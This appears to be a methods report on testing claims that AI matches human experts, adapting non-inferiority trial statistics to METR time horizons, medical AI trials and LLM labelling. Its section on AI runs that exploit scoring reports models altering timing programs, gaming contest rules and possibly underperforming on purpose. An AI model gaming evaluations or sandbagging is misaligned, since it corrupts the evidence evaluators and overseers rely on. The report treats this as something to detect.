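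Leaving out failed attempts is another source of error, because it makes a task look shorter than it is if only the fastest people finish. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A shared error multiplies the horizons of old and new models by the same factor, so it has little effect on the trend. But a claim that an AI can do what experts do in eight hours depends on the horizon itself, and an error of this size could easily reverse that claim. The trend might also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

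### Reporting the human baseline

Published reports often leave out the information needed to judge such errors. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI with questions about images. About 51% had no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit for the human participants.

Without these details, other researchers may be unable to reproduce a baseline. The published human score on one benchmark, V*, was about 99%, but participants in the new study averaged at most 61%. The comparison is approximate because the new study used a sample of the questions and changed the answer format. Some visual details may also have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and reporting how many people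 answered each question and how much they agreed.

McCaslin and colleagues developed their standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For a human baseline, a report must at least state:

- how many people took part and what qualifications they had
- what they scored, using suitable summary statistics
- how much time and which resources they had

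For full credit, a report must also explain how the researchers recruited and motivated the participants, how much time they actually spent, and how uncertain the human scores are. A report without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. The standard covers chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to AI systems that improve themselves.

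For parity claims, it would need stricter rules on uncertainty. One of its example answers gives an average score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same average. If that is the spread between runs, the standard error is 8.2/√10, or 2.6 points, and two standard errors either side of the average give almost exactly the published interval. The interval would then reflect only the variation between runs of the same model on the same questions, not the variation from using different questions.

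A report on parity should also give the number of task families, experts and attempts per expert. It should state whether the confidence interval allows for new tasks and new experts, and which observations the analysts treated as independent.

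## Study faults that make AI and experts look alike

A study with many tasks, many experts and a correct confidence interval can still wrongly conclude that an AI matches the experts. The interval accounts for chance, but not for faults that change the average measured gap between the AI and the experts, such as a grader who often can't tell good work from bad.

Investigators in a superiority trial want to find a difference, so faults that hide differences work against them. If patients forget to take a new drug, its maker will probably fail to show that it beats a placebo. In a non-inferiority trial, the same forgetfulness could make two drugs look alike, which is what the maker hopes to show. Schumi and Wittes (2011) wrote in *Through the looking glass* that such trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagined a trial in which a randomization error gave half of each group the new drug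 and half the old one. The two groups would have similar results however different the drugs were, so the new drug would very probably pass.

The same thing could happen in an AI study if experts who are supposed to work alone use the AI. If half of them submit its answers, a true gap of 20 points appears as only 10.

### Assay sensitivity

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US text of ICH E10, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A successful superiority trial demonstrates its own assay sensitivity by finding a difference, but a successful non-inferiority trial provides no evidence of it, because two drugs will look equally good whether both work or neither does.

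Investigators therefore have to show that earlier trials of the same design regularly showed that the established drug worked better than a placebo, and that they ran the new trial well enough to do the same. For some conditions, including depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo even in good trials. If that happens more than occasionally, only a superiority result is interpretable under the guideline.

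A set of research tasks has assay sensitivity if it separates strong researchers from weak ones. If senior scientists and first-year students get the same scores, an AI that matches the scientists has only been shown to do as well as the students.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Suppose experts solve 80% of moderately difficult tasks and an AI solves 60%, so the difference d is −20 points. If 60% of a test's tasks are so easy that everyone solves them and the rest are moderately difficult, the experts' overall rate is 92% and the AI's is 84%, so d is only −8 points. Tasks that nobody can solve would also push d towards zero.

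Easy tasks also narrow the confidence interval, because success rates near 100% vary less. With 200 tasks on each side, a typical interval would run from about −14 to −2 points, and the AI would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 15 points.

METR's own tasks have this problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded task set behind its time horizons as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to the top of what it could measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the horizons were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Fixing one mistake in the statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported that AI capabilities relevant to R&D were getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant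 model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by first trying tasks on a few people and keeping those that produce a wide range of scores. The EMA draft recommends sensitive outcomes for similar reasons, and advises against turning a continuous measure into success or failure. In a contest to speed up a training script, for example, evaluators should record the running time, not just whether it met a target.

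### Noisy graders

Random grading errors can shrink a gap even when the grader is impartial. Suppose the grader gives the wrong verdict on a share e of all solutions, passing some bad ones and failing some good ones. If the true success rate is r, the recorded rate is

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r

Subtracting the experts' recorded rate from the AI's cancels the first e, which leaves

recorded d = (1 − 2e) × true d

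In the table, the experts' true rate is 80%, the AI's is 60% and the margin is 15 points, so the AI should fail.

| Grading errors | Experts' recorded rate | AI's recorded rate | Recorded d | Chance of passing, 200 tasks per side | Chance of passing, 1,000 tasks per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | −20 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 74% | 58% | −16 | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 68% | 56% | −12 | 9% | 29% |
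| 30% | 62% | 54% | −8 | 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 85% | Over 99% |

If errors bring the measured gap between the AI and the experts inside the margin, a larger study is more likely to wrongly conclude that they match, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. For example, if grades were assigned by coin toss, almost any AI would pass the test given enough tasks.

Evaluators can estimate e by slipping in solutions of known quality among the others, then divide the recorded difference and both ends of its interval by 1 − 2e. With a 20% error rate, this corrects a recorded difference of −12 back to −20. The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on human and AI work. If the grader passed a fifth of the AI's failures but made no other mistakes, the AI's recorded rate would rise to 68%, and the formula would not apply.

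On a scale from 0 to 100, errors that average out to zero don't change the expected value of d. They widen the interval, which makes an inconclusive result more likely and parity harder to show. The FDA guideline notes that this gives investigators a strong reason to avoid poor measurement even in non-inferiority trials. Careless grading makes parity easier to show only when it shrinks the gap between AI and experts, as happens when graders avoid extreme scores. If they place every solution halfway between its true score and 50, true scores of 80 and 60 become 65 and 55.

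### Experts below their best

Some faults lower only the experts' scores, which raises d. Experts may be given too little time, paid too little to make a serious effort, or told too little about the code they are working on. The equivalent in a drug trial is giving patients too small a dose of the established drug.

Suppose the AI averages 57 points and experts would average 60 with a full day, but the evaluator gives the experts only two hours and they average 50. The AI's 3-point shortfall becomes a 7-point lead. Weakening the expert group can therefore make the AI look superior, whereas low grading accuracy can at worst make the two sides look equal. A significant difference shows that the study can detect differences, but not that the comparison was fair.

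One warning sign is a comparison group that does much worse than similar groups did in earlier studies. When a trial has no placebo group, the EMA expects companies to compare the established drug's results, the patients' characteristics, departures from the plan and missing data with those of earlier trials. Someone evaluating an AI could compare the experts' scores and hours with those from earlier studies, if those studies published them.

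### Experts who drop out or fail

The effect of dropouts depends on who leaves and how the analyst counts them. Suppose 20 experts accept a task. Fourteen finish and average 66 points. The other six give up, and their partial work would average 40. The AI averages 57.

| Treatment of the six dropouts | Experts' average | d |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 66.0 | −9.0 |
| Score their partial work | 58.2 | −1.2 |
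| Give them zero | 46.2 | +10.8 |

In METR's time horizons, leaving out failed human attempts worked against the AI, as ErnestScribbler found.

Drug trials have two standard ways of handling patients who don't follow the trial's plan. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the plan.

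Intention-to-treat analysis is the usual choice for superiority trials because it preserves the balance created by randomization. But in a non-inferiority trial, including patients who stop or switch treatments can make the groups look more alike. An analysis that excludes them keeps the treatments distinct but may make the groups unequal, for example if the sickest patients stopped taking one drug and not the other. The two analyses have different weaknesses, so a result that holds in both is more convincing. According to Schumi and Wittes, the EMEA's 2000 guidance required non-inferiority in both analyses, while the FDA advised investigators to plan both and warned that it would look closely at any discrepancy.

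Schumi and Wittes think the remedy for sloppiness is a better-run trial, with intention-to-treat as the main analysis. The EMA draft has moved in that direction. Under the draft, companies should generally avoid using per-protocol groups by default and should plan in advance how they will handle each kind of departure from the protocol.

In an AI comparison, the closest equivalent to an intention-to-treat analysis is to score everyone who accepted the task on whatever they had at the deadline. The same rule should apply to AI runs that crash or run out of budget. Evaluators should also report the result for only the people who finished. If only one of the two analyses supports parity, the claim depends on assumptions about the dropouts.

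### AI runs that exploit the scoring

An AI can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the program that measures its speed. If it does this on 10% of the tasks, all of which it would otherwise have failed, d rises by 10 points.

Cheating by models is a common problem in evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable led both in a contest to train an image classifier quickly and in exploiting the wording of the rules. The scores came from running each solution 200 times. Repeated runs make the timing more precise, but they don't correct for a solution that breaks the spirit of the task, because it does so in every run.

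Evaluators need to read the AI's solutions, or have a monitor flag suspicious ones, and decide beforehand that an exploit counts as a failure for both people and AI. A model might also do badly on purpose, which would lower d and could support a false rule-out claim. In its review, METR found this unlikely for GPT-5, and it has since improved its monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

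### A check before the parity claim

A placebo group is the best way to show that a drug trial has assay sensitivity. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial could not detect an effective drug, so the investigators disregard its non-inferiority result.

AI evaluators could add a group of novices, such as students with a little training in machine learning, or a deliberately weakened AI, such as an older model or the same model with a small budget. They would commit to ignoring any parity result unless the study also showed that this group did worse than the experts. Comparing experts with the starting code is cheaper, but the code is much easier to beat. Experts could improve on it even in a study that can't distinguish them from mediocre researchers.

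This check needs a stricter standard than statistical significance. Suppose novices solve 40% of the tasks, experts solve 80%, and the grader is wrong a quarter of the time. The grading errors halve every gap, so the novices appear to be 20 points behind instead of 40. With 200 tasks on each side, that difference would almost certainly be significant, so the study would pass the check. But an AI that was truly 20 points behind the experts would appear to be only 10 points behind, and could pass with a 15-point margin.

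Evaluators can make the check stricter in two ways. They can require the gap between novices and experts to be about as large as in earlier studies, just as the EMA expects the established drug to beat the placebo by about as much as it did before. Or they can choose a comparison group that falls short of the experts by only slightly more than the margin. A weakened AI is convenient for this, because evaluators can adjust its budget until a pilot study shows the right shortfall. Detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60% with 80% power takes about 80 tasks per group.

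If the study fails the check, it supports neither parity nor a rule-out claim. A study that passes may still be unfair, because novices can help reveal easy tasks, erratic graders and experts who made little effort, but not a loophole that only the AI exploits. The EMA wants companies to specify in advance how they will assess assay sensitivity. AI evaluators should do the same, because a developer who liked the parity result would be tempted to excuse a failed check.

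### Old baselines

New expert attempts are expensive, so evaluators often reuse old ones. This relies on what drug regulators call the constancy assumption, which here means that today's experts would perform about as well as those in the old baseline.

Better software may have made the baseline too low, which would push d upwards. But the baseline could also be too high for people who are out of practice at working without AI. One of the researchers on METR's 2025 study of programmers suggested, in a comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, that heavy use of AI might make people worse at programming without it. AI would then look more helpful even if it had not improved. The researcher concluded that it was hard to say what the right baseline should be.

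Expert baselines differ in how much AI help they include. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the human participants on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, were allowed to use language models. The WeirdML baseline is instead a language model's estimate of how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help. An AI could match one of these baselines and not the other. A baseline of experts with AI help also changes over time, because the help keeps improving.

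A partial solution is to ask a few of today's experts to repeat some of the old tasks under the original conditions. If their scores differ clearly from the old ones, the evaluator should replace the baseline. But a new baseline requires experts to work unaided, and many of those who could provide it no longer want to.

### The disappearing unaided expert

METR's experiments with open-source programmers are the best evidence of this. The first, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The second began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Some programmers declined to join the second experiment because they did not want to work without AI.

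With AI, the ten programmers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the true effect.

Even among the programmers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay METR offered probably contributed to this reluctance, but METR thinks the main cause was that programmers expected more from AI.

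The experiments measured how much AI helps people, not whether AI can match them. But the group without AI is the human baseline that most parity claims need, and it is losing people and tasks. If programmers withhold the tasks that AI does best, comparing AI and people on the remaining tasks will lower d. Low pay and lost practice may raise it. Nobody knows the net effect, and recruiting more of the same people would not remove it.

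Other researchers have had similar difficulties. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, in fields from biosecurity to education. The problems they list include changing baselines and the difficulty of keeping control groups free of AI now that it is part of ordinary work.

METR listed several alternatives. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving every programmer a fixed task would stop them from withholding tasks that suit AI. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce that problem, but make recruitment harder and lower statistical power. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of AI agents working alone.

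METR's November 2026 pilot avoided the recruitment problem by having no unaided group, so it can't provide the missing baseline for unaided work. For parity claims, short, well-paid sessions on fixed tasks seem most promising, though experts may still be out of practice at working without AI.

### Biocreep

If an expert baseline is unavailable or too expensive, a developer may compare each new system with the last one that passed. The permitted shortfalls can then add up, which drug researchers call biocreep. Schumi and Wittes warn that with wide margins, two such steps could lead from an effective drug to one that is worse than a placebo.

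Suppose experts solve 70% of tasks and the margin is 10 points. A developer shows that system A is non-inferior to the experts and then replaces it with two cheaper versions in turn. The table gives typical results for studies with 2,000 tasks on each side.

| Comparison | True success rates | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Verdict at a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with experts | 64% and 70% | −8.9 to −3.1 | Non-inferior |
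| B with A | 58% and 64% | −9.0 to −3.0 | Non-inferior |
| C with B | 52% and 58% | −9.1 to −2.9 | Non-inferior |
| C with experts | 52% and 70% | −21.0 to −15.0 | Worse by more than the margin |

All three tests in the chain are correct, but "C matches the experts" is false. New flagship models are usually better than the ones they replace, so this drift is more likely when developers switch to cheaper versions. It could also affect automated graders. A developer might validate the first grader against human reviewers and each later grader against the one before it, until the scores no longer reflect human judgement.

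A developer who cannot compare C directly with experts can add up the three estimated shortfalls and combine their sampling errors, much as the synthesis method does for drugs. The total is −18 points, with an interval from about −23 to −13 if the studies are independent. The whole interval is below −10, so the developer can reject parity at the 10-point margin, provided that the original human baseline still holds.

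## Formal tests of AI against experts in medicine and data labelling

Medical researchers already use non-inferiority tests to compare AI with human experts. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compares AI with sonographers, who record and measure ultrasound scans, at estimating how well the heart pumps. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with radiologists at finding prostate cancer on MRI scans.

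Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader detects, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom the reader correctly clears. AUROC combines the two over every threshold for flagging a patient as having cancer. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

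| | MASAI | Heart scans | PI-CAI, reader study | PI-CAI, routine practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Blinded randomised trial | Both sides read the same old scans | AI reads old scans, compared with the hospitals' original readings |
| Experts | Two radiologists per scan | 25 sonographers | 62 radiologists from 20 countries | Hospital radiologists with patient history and colleagues' advice |
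| Outcome | Cancers that appear between screenings | Readings that a cardiologist changed by more than 5 points | AUROC | Specificity, at a sensitivity of 96.1% |
| Margin | 20% more cancers | 5 percentage points | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sample | 105,915 women | 3,495 scans | 400 scans | 1,000 scans |
| AI and experts | 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 | 16.8% and 27.2% | 0.91 and 0.86 | 68.9% and 69.0% |
| 95% interval | Ratio from 0.65 to 1.18 | Difference from −13.2 to −7.7 | Lower limit of difference +0.02 | Lower limit of difference −0.04 |
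| Published verdict | Non-inferior | Superior | Superior | Non-inferiority "not confirmed" |

Only PI-CAI tested AI alone against experts. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. AI determined whether a second radiologist should also read it, and helped radiologists spot cancers. In the heart trial, AI replaced the sonographer's first measurement, but a cardiologist made the final assessment. Those two trials support claims about workflows that include AI, not about AI replacing the whole team.

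### MASAI's 175 cancers

AI support lets a screening programme manage with fewer radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier MASAI results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, without more false positives. The danger was that, with less reading, more cancers would be missed and appear later as "interval cancers". A 20% margin would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether the saved work justifies that increase is a medical judgement.

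The result passed narrowly, since the upper limit of the ratio was 1.18 and the margin was 1.20. The published p-value of 0.41 comes from the ordinary test for a difference. A test against the margin would give about 0.02.

MASAI was enormous, but the precision of its main result depends on the number of interval cancers, not the number of women. With about 53,000 women in each group, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reported, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then approximately

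√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15

which reproduces the published interval. If the two groups had tied, the upper limit would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. In fact, if AI-supported screening were exactly as good as standard screening, a trial with 175 interval cancers would have only about a 22% chance of passing. An 80% chance would take about 940 cancers, and therefore more than half a million women. MASAI passed because the AI group did somewhat better than the control group.

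Other results are consistent with this finding. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures are not fully independent of the interval-cancer result, because the same interval cancers count as misses when sensitivity is calculated.

### Blinding the cardiologists

The heart trial measured ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. Cardiologists received each scan with one set of tracings, made by either the AI or a sonographer, and corrected the tracings if necessary. If they corrected the AI's tracings less often than the sonographers', the AI's initial tracings were presumably better.

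That inference fails if cardiologists treat human and machine work differently, so the researchers hid the source of each tracing. When asked to guess the source, the cardiologists were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest. To keep the two kinds of tracing alike, the researchers let the AI annotate only one heartbeat per scan, though it could have annotated all of them.

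Blinding doesn't prevent anchoring, in which people are swayed by the first number they see. Final readings differed by about 3 points on average from the initial ones, but by 6 or 7 from another cardiologist's earlier reading of the same scan. Anchoring could have made a poor initial reading look acceptable. He et al. therefore also compared the final readings with the earlier ones, which neither the AI nor the sonographers had influenced. The two readings differed by more than 5 points in 50.1% of the AI group and 54.5% of the sonographer group. The AI's advantage was smaller on this measure, but the confidence interval for the difference (−7.8 to −1.2 percentage points) still excluded zero.

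The justification for the margin is less convincing than the blinding. The researchers chose 5% because it was smaller than the normal variation when people measure the same heart twice. But that variation is measured in points of ejection fraction, while the main outcome was the percentage of scans changed. They had expected cardiologists to change 8% of the sonographers' readings, so the margin would have allowed a rate of almost 13% for the AI. Their written rule also compares the lower limit of the interval with 5%, but the upper limit is the relevant one when a higher rate is worse. These problems don't change the conclusion, because the upper limit was −7.7, well below the margin.

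The trial left out 274 scans that the sonographers could not measure, so the claim that the AI is as good as a sonographer applies only to scans that a sonographer can measure. On the poor-quality scans that remained, the AI had practically no advantage.

### Which radiologists?

In PI-CAI, the AI outperformed the 62 radiologists who volunteered for the reader study but had no lead over radiologists in routine practice. Saha explained in a UroToday interview, *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025), that the volunteers worked without patient histories or advice from colleagues. The radiologists in routine practice had both. A developer who reported only the reader study would be comparing the AI with experts working below their best.

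Saha and colleagues wrote that the AI was not confirmed to be non-inferior to routine practice because its specificity was 0.1 percentage points lower. In the interview, Saha said the difference was half a percentage point, or one extra false positive. But the lower confidence limit of −0.04 was within the margin of 0.05, so the AI passed by the usual rule unless one of the published figures is wrong.

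The choice of margin can determine the result of a non-inferiority test. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested a commercial system on 252 patients and called it non-inferior with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.95 for radiologists. The researchers had set a margin of 10%. The system would almost certainly have failed with PI-CAI's margin of 0.05, because passing would have required a confidence interval that extended less than 0.01 below the observed difference of −0.04.

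Showing that AI alone matches experts also doesn't establish how well experts will do with its help. According to Saha, a follow-up to PI-CAI, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, found that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but that AI alone did better still. The likely reason is that radiologists sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. All these comparisons used old scans. EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection* describes a planned trial, PARADIGM, that will test AI on new patients at up to 45 centres.

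### An average that hides equal skill

An AI that is only as good as each of many experts can look better than all of them when it is compared with their average. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* that doctors with the same skill may differ in how readily they flag a possible problem.

Averaging the results of doctors who use different thresholds can make an equally skilled AI look better than them. Suppose a cautious doctor flags 64% of healthy patients and 80% of ill ones, while a relaxed doctor flags 4% and 20%. If both lie on the same curve, on which the detection rate is the square root of the false alarm rate, they are equally good at telling the patients apart. On average, they flag 34% of the healthy and 50% of the ill. An AI on that curve that flags 34% of the healthy would detect √0.34, or 58%, of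 the ill, which is 8 points above the doctors' average. The PI-CAI finding that AI produced half as many false positives as radiologists was also based on the radiologists' average threshold, so it could be exaggerated for the same reason.

Feng and colleagues instead compared an algorithm with each doctor separately. Their data came from free health checks for Chinese couples planning a pregnancy, at which doctors predicted whether the birth would go badly. The algorithm replaced a doctor only if the researchers were at least 95% confident that one of its settings would both catch more bad outcomes and raise fewer false alarms than the doctor. It met that standard for 46.1% of doctors. On separate data, replacing only those doctors raised the detection rate by 46.6% and cut the false alarm rate by 10.1%.

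This is a superiority test for each doctor, with the burden of proof on the algorithm. A doctor with few recorded cases will usually keep the job because the evidence that the algorithm is better is too weak. The median doctor had about 400 diagnoses. Feng and colleagues caution that their method is less suitable for people who make only a few decisions of a given type.

### Experts' disagreement as the yardstick

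Some patients' diagnoses are never confirmed. Doctors seldom take a biopsy when a prostate scan looks clear, so a missed cancer may never be found. In the three patient groups chosen for a larger successor to PI-CAI, between 33% and 67% of patients had no confirmed diagnosis. The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), therefore proposes a test of "interchangeability". The AI passes if it agrees with the diagnosis from normal care at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of 0.05. This test can include every patient, but it rewards an AI for repeating the doctors' mistakes and penalises it for correcting them.

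Experts also disagree about seizures in newborn babies, which they identify from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection*, examined several tests that researchers have used to claim expert-level performance. Most of them rely on Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

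κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If seizures are rare, two experts might agree on 96% of the recording when chance alone would produce 92% agreement. Then κ is (0.96 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92), or only 0.5.

A "statistical Turing test" replaces each expert in turn with the AI and measures how much agreement (κ) changes. If agreement hardly drops, the AI agrees with the other experts about as well as the expert it replaced. The AI passed the original version if the confidence interval for the change included zero for at least one replaced expert. This criterion treats a non-significant difference as parity and gives the AI several chances to pass. Kljajic and colleagues turned the method into a non-inferiority test, in which the 5th percentile of the change in κ must lie above a negative margin.

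The margin was based on the uncertainty in the experts' own κ, measured as the distance from its mean to its 2.5th percentile when the data were resampled. This is convenient but hard to defend as a tolerable loss, because it depends on how much data the study has. With four times as many recordings, the margin would be about half as wide, although a missed seizure would be no more harmful.

### Testing the tests

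To find out which tests would pass experts and fail non-experts, Kljajic and colleagues simulated people whose skill they knew. They generated a true pattern of seizures, then experts who followed it closely and non-experts who reported too many seizures, reported too few or made errors in no particular direction. Each of the 116 simulated datasets had 30 people, including 1 to 29 experts. The researchers treated each person in turn as the AI and used every test to compare that person with the other 29.

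The researchers scored each test by the share of people it classified correctly, giving more weight to datasets with more experts. A test that passed everyone would score 0.656.

| Test | The AI passes if | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, average | The average change in κ is within the margin | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Turing test, majority | The change is within the margin for most experts it replaces | 0.85 to 0.93 |
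| Turing test, all | The change is within the margin for every expert | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Turing test, any | The change is within the margin for at least one expert | 0.66 |
| Agreement with consensus, using κ | Its interval overlaps the interval for agreement among experts, or lies above it | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Pairwise non-inferiority | Its worst shortfall is no larger than the worst between two experts | 0.66 to 0.69 |

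The average version of the Turing test was clearly the best. The version that required success against every expert rejected many real experts, and the version that required success against any one of them passed nearly everyone. The pairwise non-inferiority test did almost as badly, because the most extreme disagreement between two experts set its margin. With AC1 instead of κ as the agreement measure, the average version's accuracy fell to between 0.80 and 0.85 when non-seizures outnumbered seizures by 25 to 1.

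These simulations serve the same purpose as adding novices to a study, but the non-experts were deliberately inaccurate, and a real doctor with slightly too little training would be harder to detect. One of the researchers, Hogan, also led the study that introduced the original Turing test, so comparisons by other groups would be useful.

The tests also gave conflicting results for a real system. Kljajic and colleagues applied them to a 2019 seizure detector with an AUROC of 0.908, which an earlier study had reported to be non-inferior to experts. The detector passed the test of agreement with consensus but failed all four κ-based Turing tests. In the average version of these, the 5th percentile of the change was −0.176, beyond the margin of 0.077. Anyone who chose the test after seeing these results could have reported either a pass or a failure.

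### Language models as labellers

Developers often pay people to label text, for instance as true or false, and would like language models to do it instead. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses TOST to test whether swapping in the AI changes agreement by less than a margin in either direction. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which resembles κ but can handle missing labels, and sets the margin at a fraction of the difference in α between two separate groups of people.

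GPT-4o mini passed the test on MovieLens, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but failed on PolitiFact, a set of political statements that people had rated for truthfulness (p = 0.155). The researchers concluded that the model could stand in for a person when rating films but not when checking facts. However, the PolitiFact result is inconclusive. Agreement was 0.098 among people and 0.100 with the model, a difference far smaller than the margin of 0.034, so the test failed only because the data were noisy.

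A control experiment that replaced each person in turn with random labels casts more doubt on the PolitiFact test. On MovieLens, this reduced α by 0.035, more than the margin of 0.025, so the test could detect random labels there. On PolitiFact, it reduced α by only 0.008, well inside the margin. The random labels still failed (p = 0.092), but they came closer to passing than the language model did. Replacing one person in a group of 43 hardly changes the group's agreement, whatever labels the replacement gives.

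The p-values are doubtful because the formula appears to use the number of times the researchers resampled the data as the sample size. They could increase that number without collecting any new labels, and on MovieLens the p-values tended to fall as it grew.

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, avoids the problem of large groups by comparing the model with one person at a time. For each item, the researcher checks whose label fits better with those of the remaining people, the model's or the person's. Let b be the number of items on which the model fits better, c the number on which the person does, and n the total. The model beats that person if the data show that

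(b − c)/n > −ε

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model may replace the group if it beats at least half of its members, after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the labellers are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more.

Suppose the model fits better on 20 of 100 items, the person fits better on 30, and they tie on 50. The difference, model minus person, is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.07. With ε at 0.2, the one-sided p-value is about 0.08, so the model narrowly fails at the 5% level. With the same proportions on 200 items, the p-value would be about 0.02 and the model would pass. With ε at 0.1, the p-value at the same proportions would be 0.5 for any number of items. Because ε reflects the expert's wages, the verdict that the model "can replace an expert" may depend on them too.

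### What carries over to research

Many of these methods would work for comparisons between AI and machine-learning researchers. Evaluators can hide which solutions came from AI, and test AI alone separately from AI with an expert. Hiding the source may be harder for a research report than for the outline of a heart, since writing style can reveal it. Evaluators could also check their statistical test on simulated experts and non-experts before relying on it, as Kljajic and colleagues did, which takes almost no effort.

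Sample size is the main obstacle to applying these tests to research. In PI-CAI, the AI answered the same question about 1,000 scans. Research projects take far longer and vary much more. Even in the Chinese study, each doctor made 400 decisions, more than most researchers will make in their careers about which projects to pursue. Evaluators can get more cases by using short, standardised tasks, but then the parity claim covers only that kind of task.

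Medicine also has later outcomes that settle most disagreements. PI-CAI checked its scans against biopsies and at least three years of follow-up, and MASAI followed participants to find cancers that screening had missed. The value of a research idea may take years to become clear, and it never does if nobody pursues the idea. Some machine-learning tasks have a quick, objective outcome, such as the running time of a training script, and tests on these tasks are the most similar to the medical trials.

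Without such outcomes, evaluators may use agreement with experts instead. This is sensible for routine judgements, such as whether an experiment included a proper control. But it could be badly misleading for choosing or inventing research ideas, because a researcher who correctly sees promise in an idea that everyone else dismisses would fail a statistical Turing test.

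## Machine-learning tasks with automatic or rubric scoring, re-analysed

Some comparisons of AI with expert researchers score both with a program or a detailed rubric. These are the easiest to re-analyse as non-inferiority tests because the AI and the experts are scored on the same scale. The published reports seldom give a margin or an interval for the difference, so readers have to work out both from the scores.

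### The recasting method

The method has six steps:

1. State the claim: that the AI is better than the experts, no worse, or worse.
2. Describe the experts: how many took part, how long they worked, which tools they had, and whether their score is a mean or a maximum.
3. Count the independent units, usually tasks, on which both sides have scores.
4. Subtract the experts' score from the AI's to get d̂, and find the standard deviation s of the gap from one unit to the next.
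5. Calculate the 95% interval, d̂ ± t × s/√n, where n is the number of units.
6. Compare the interval with the margins, and note the smallest margin at which the AI would pass.

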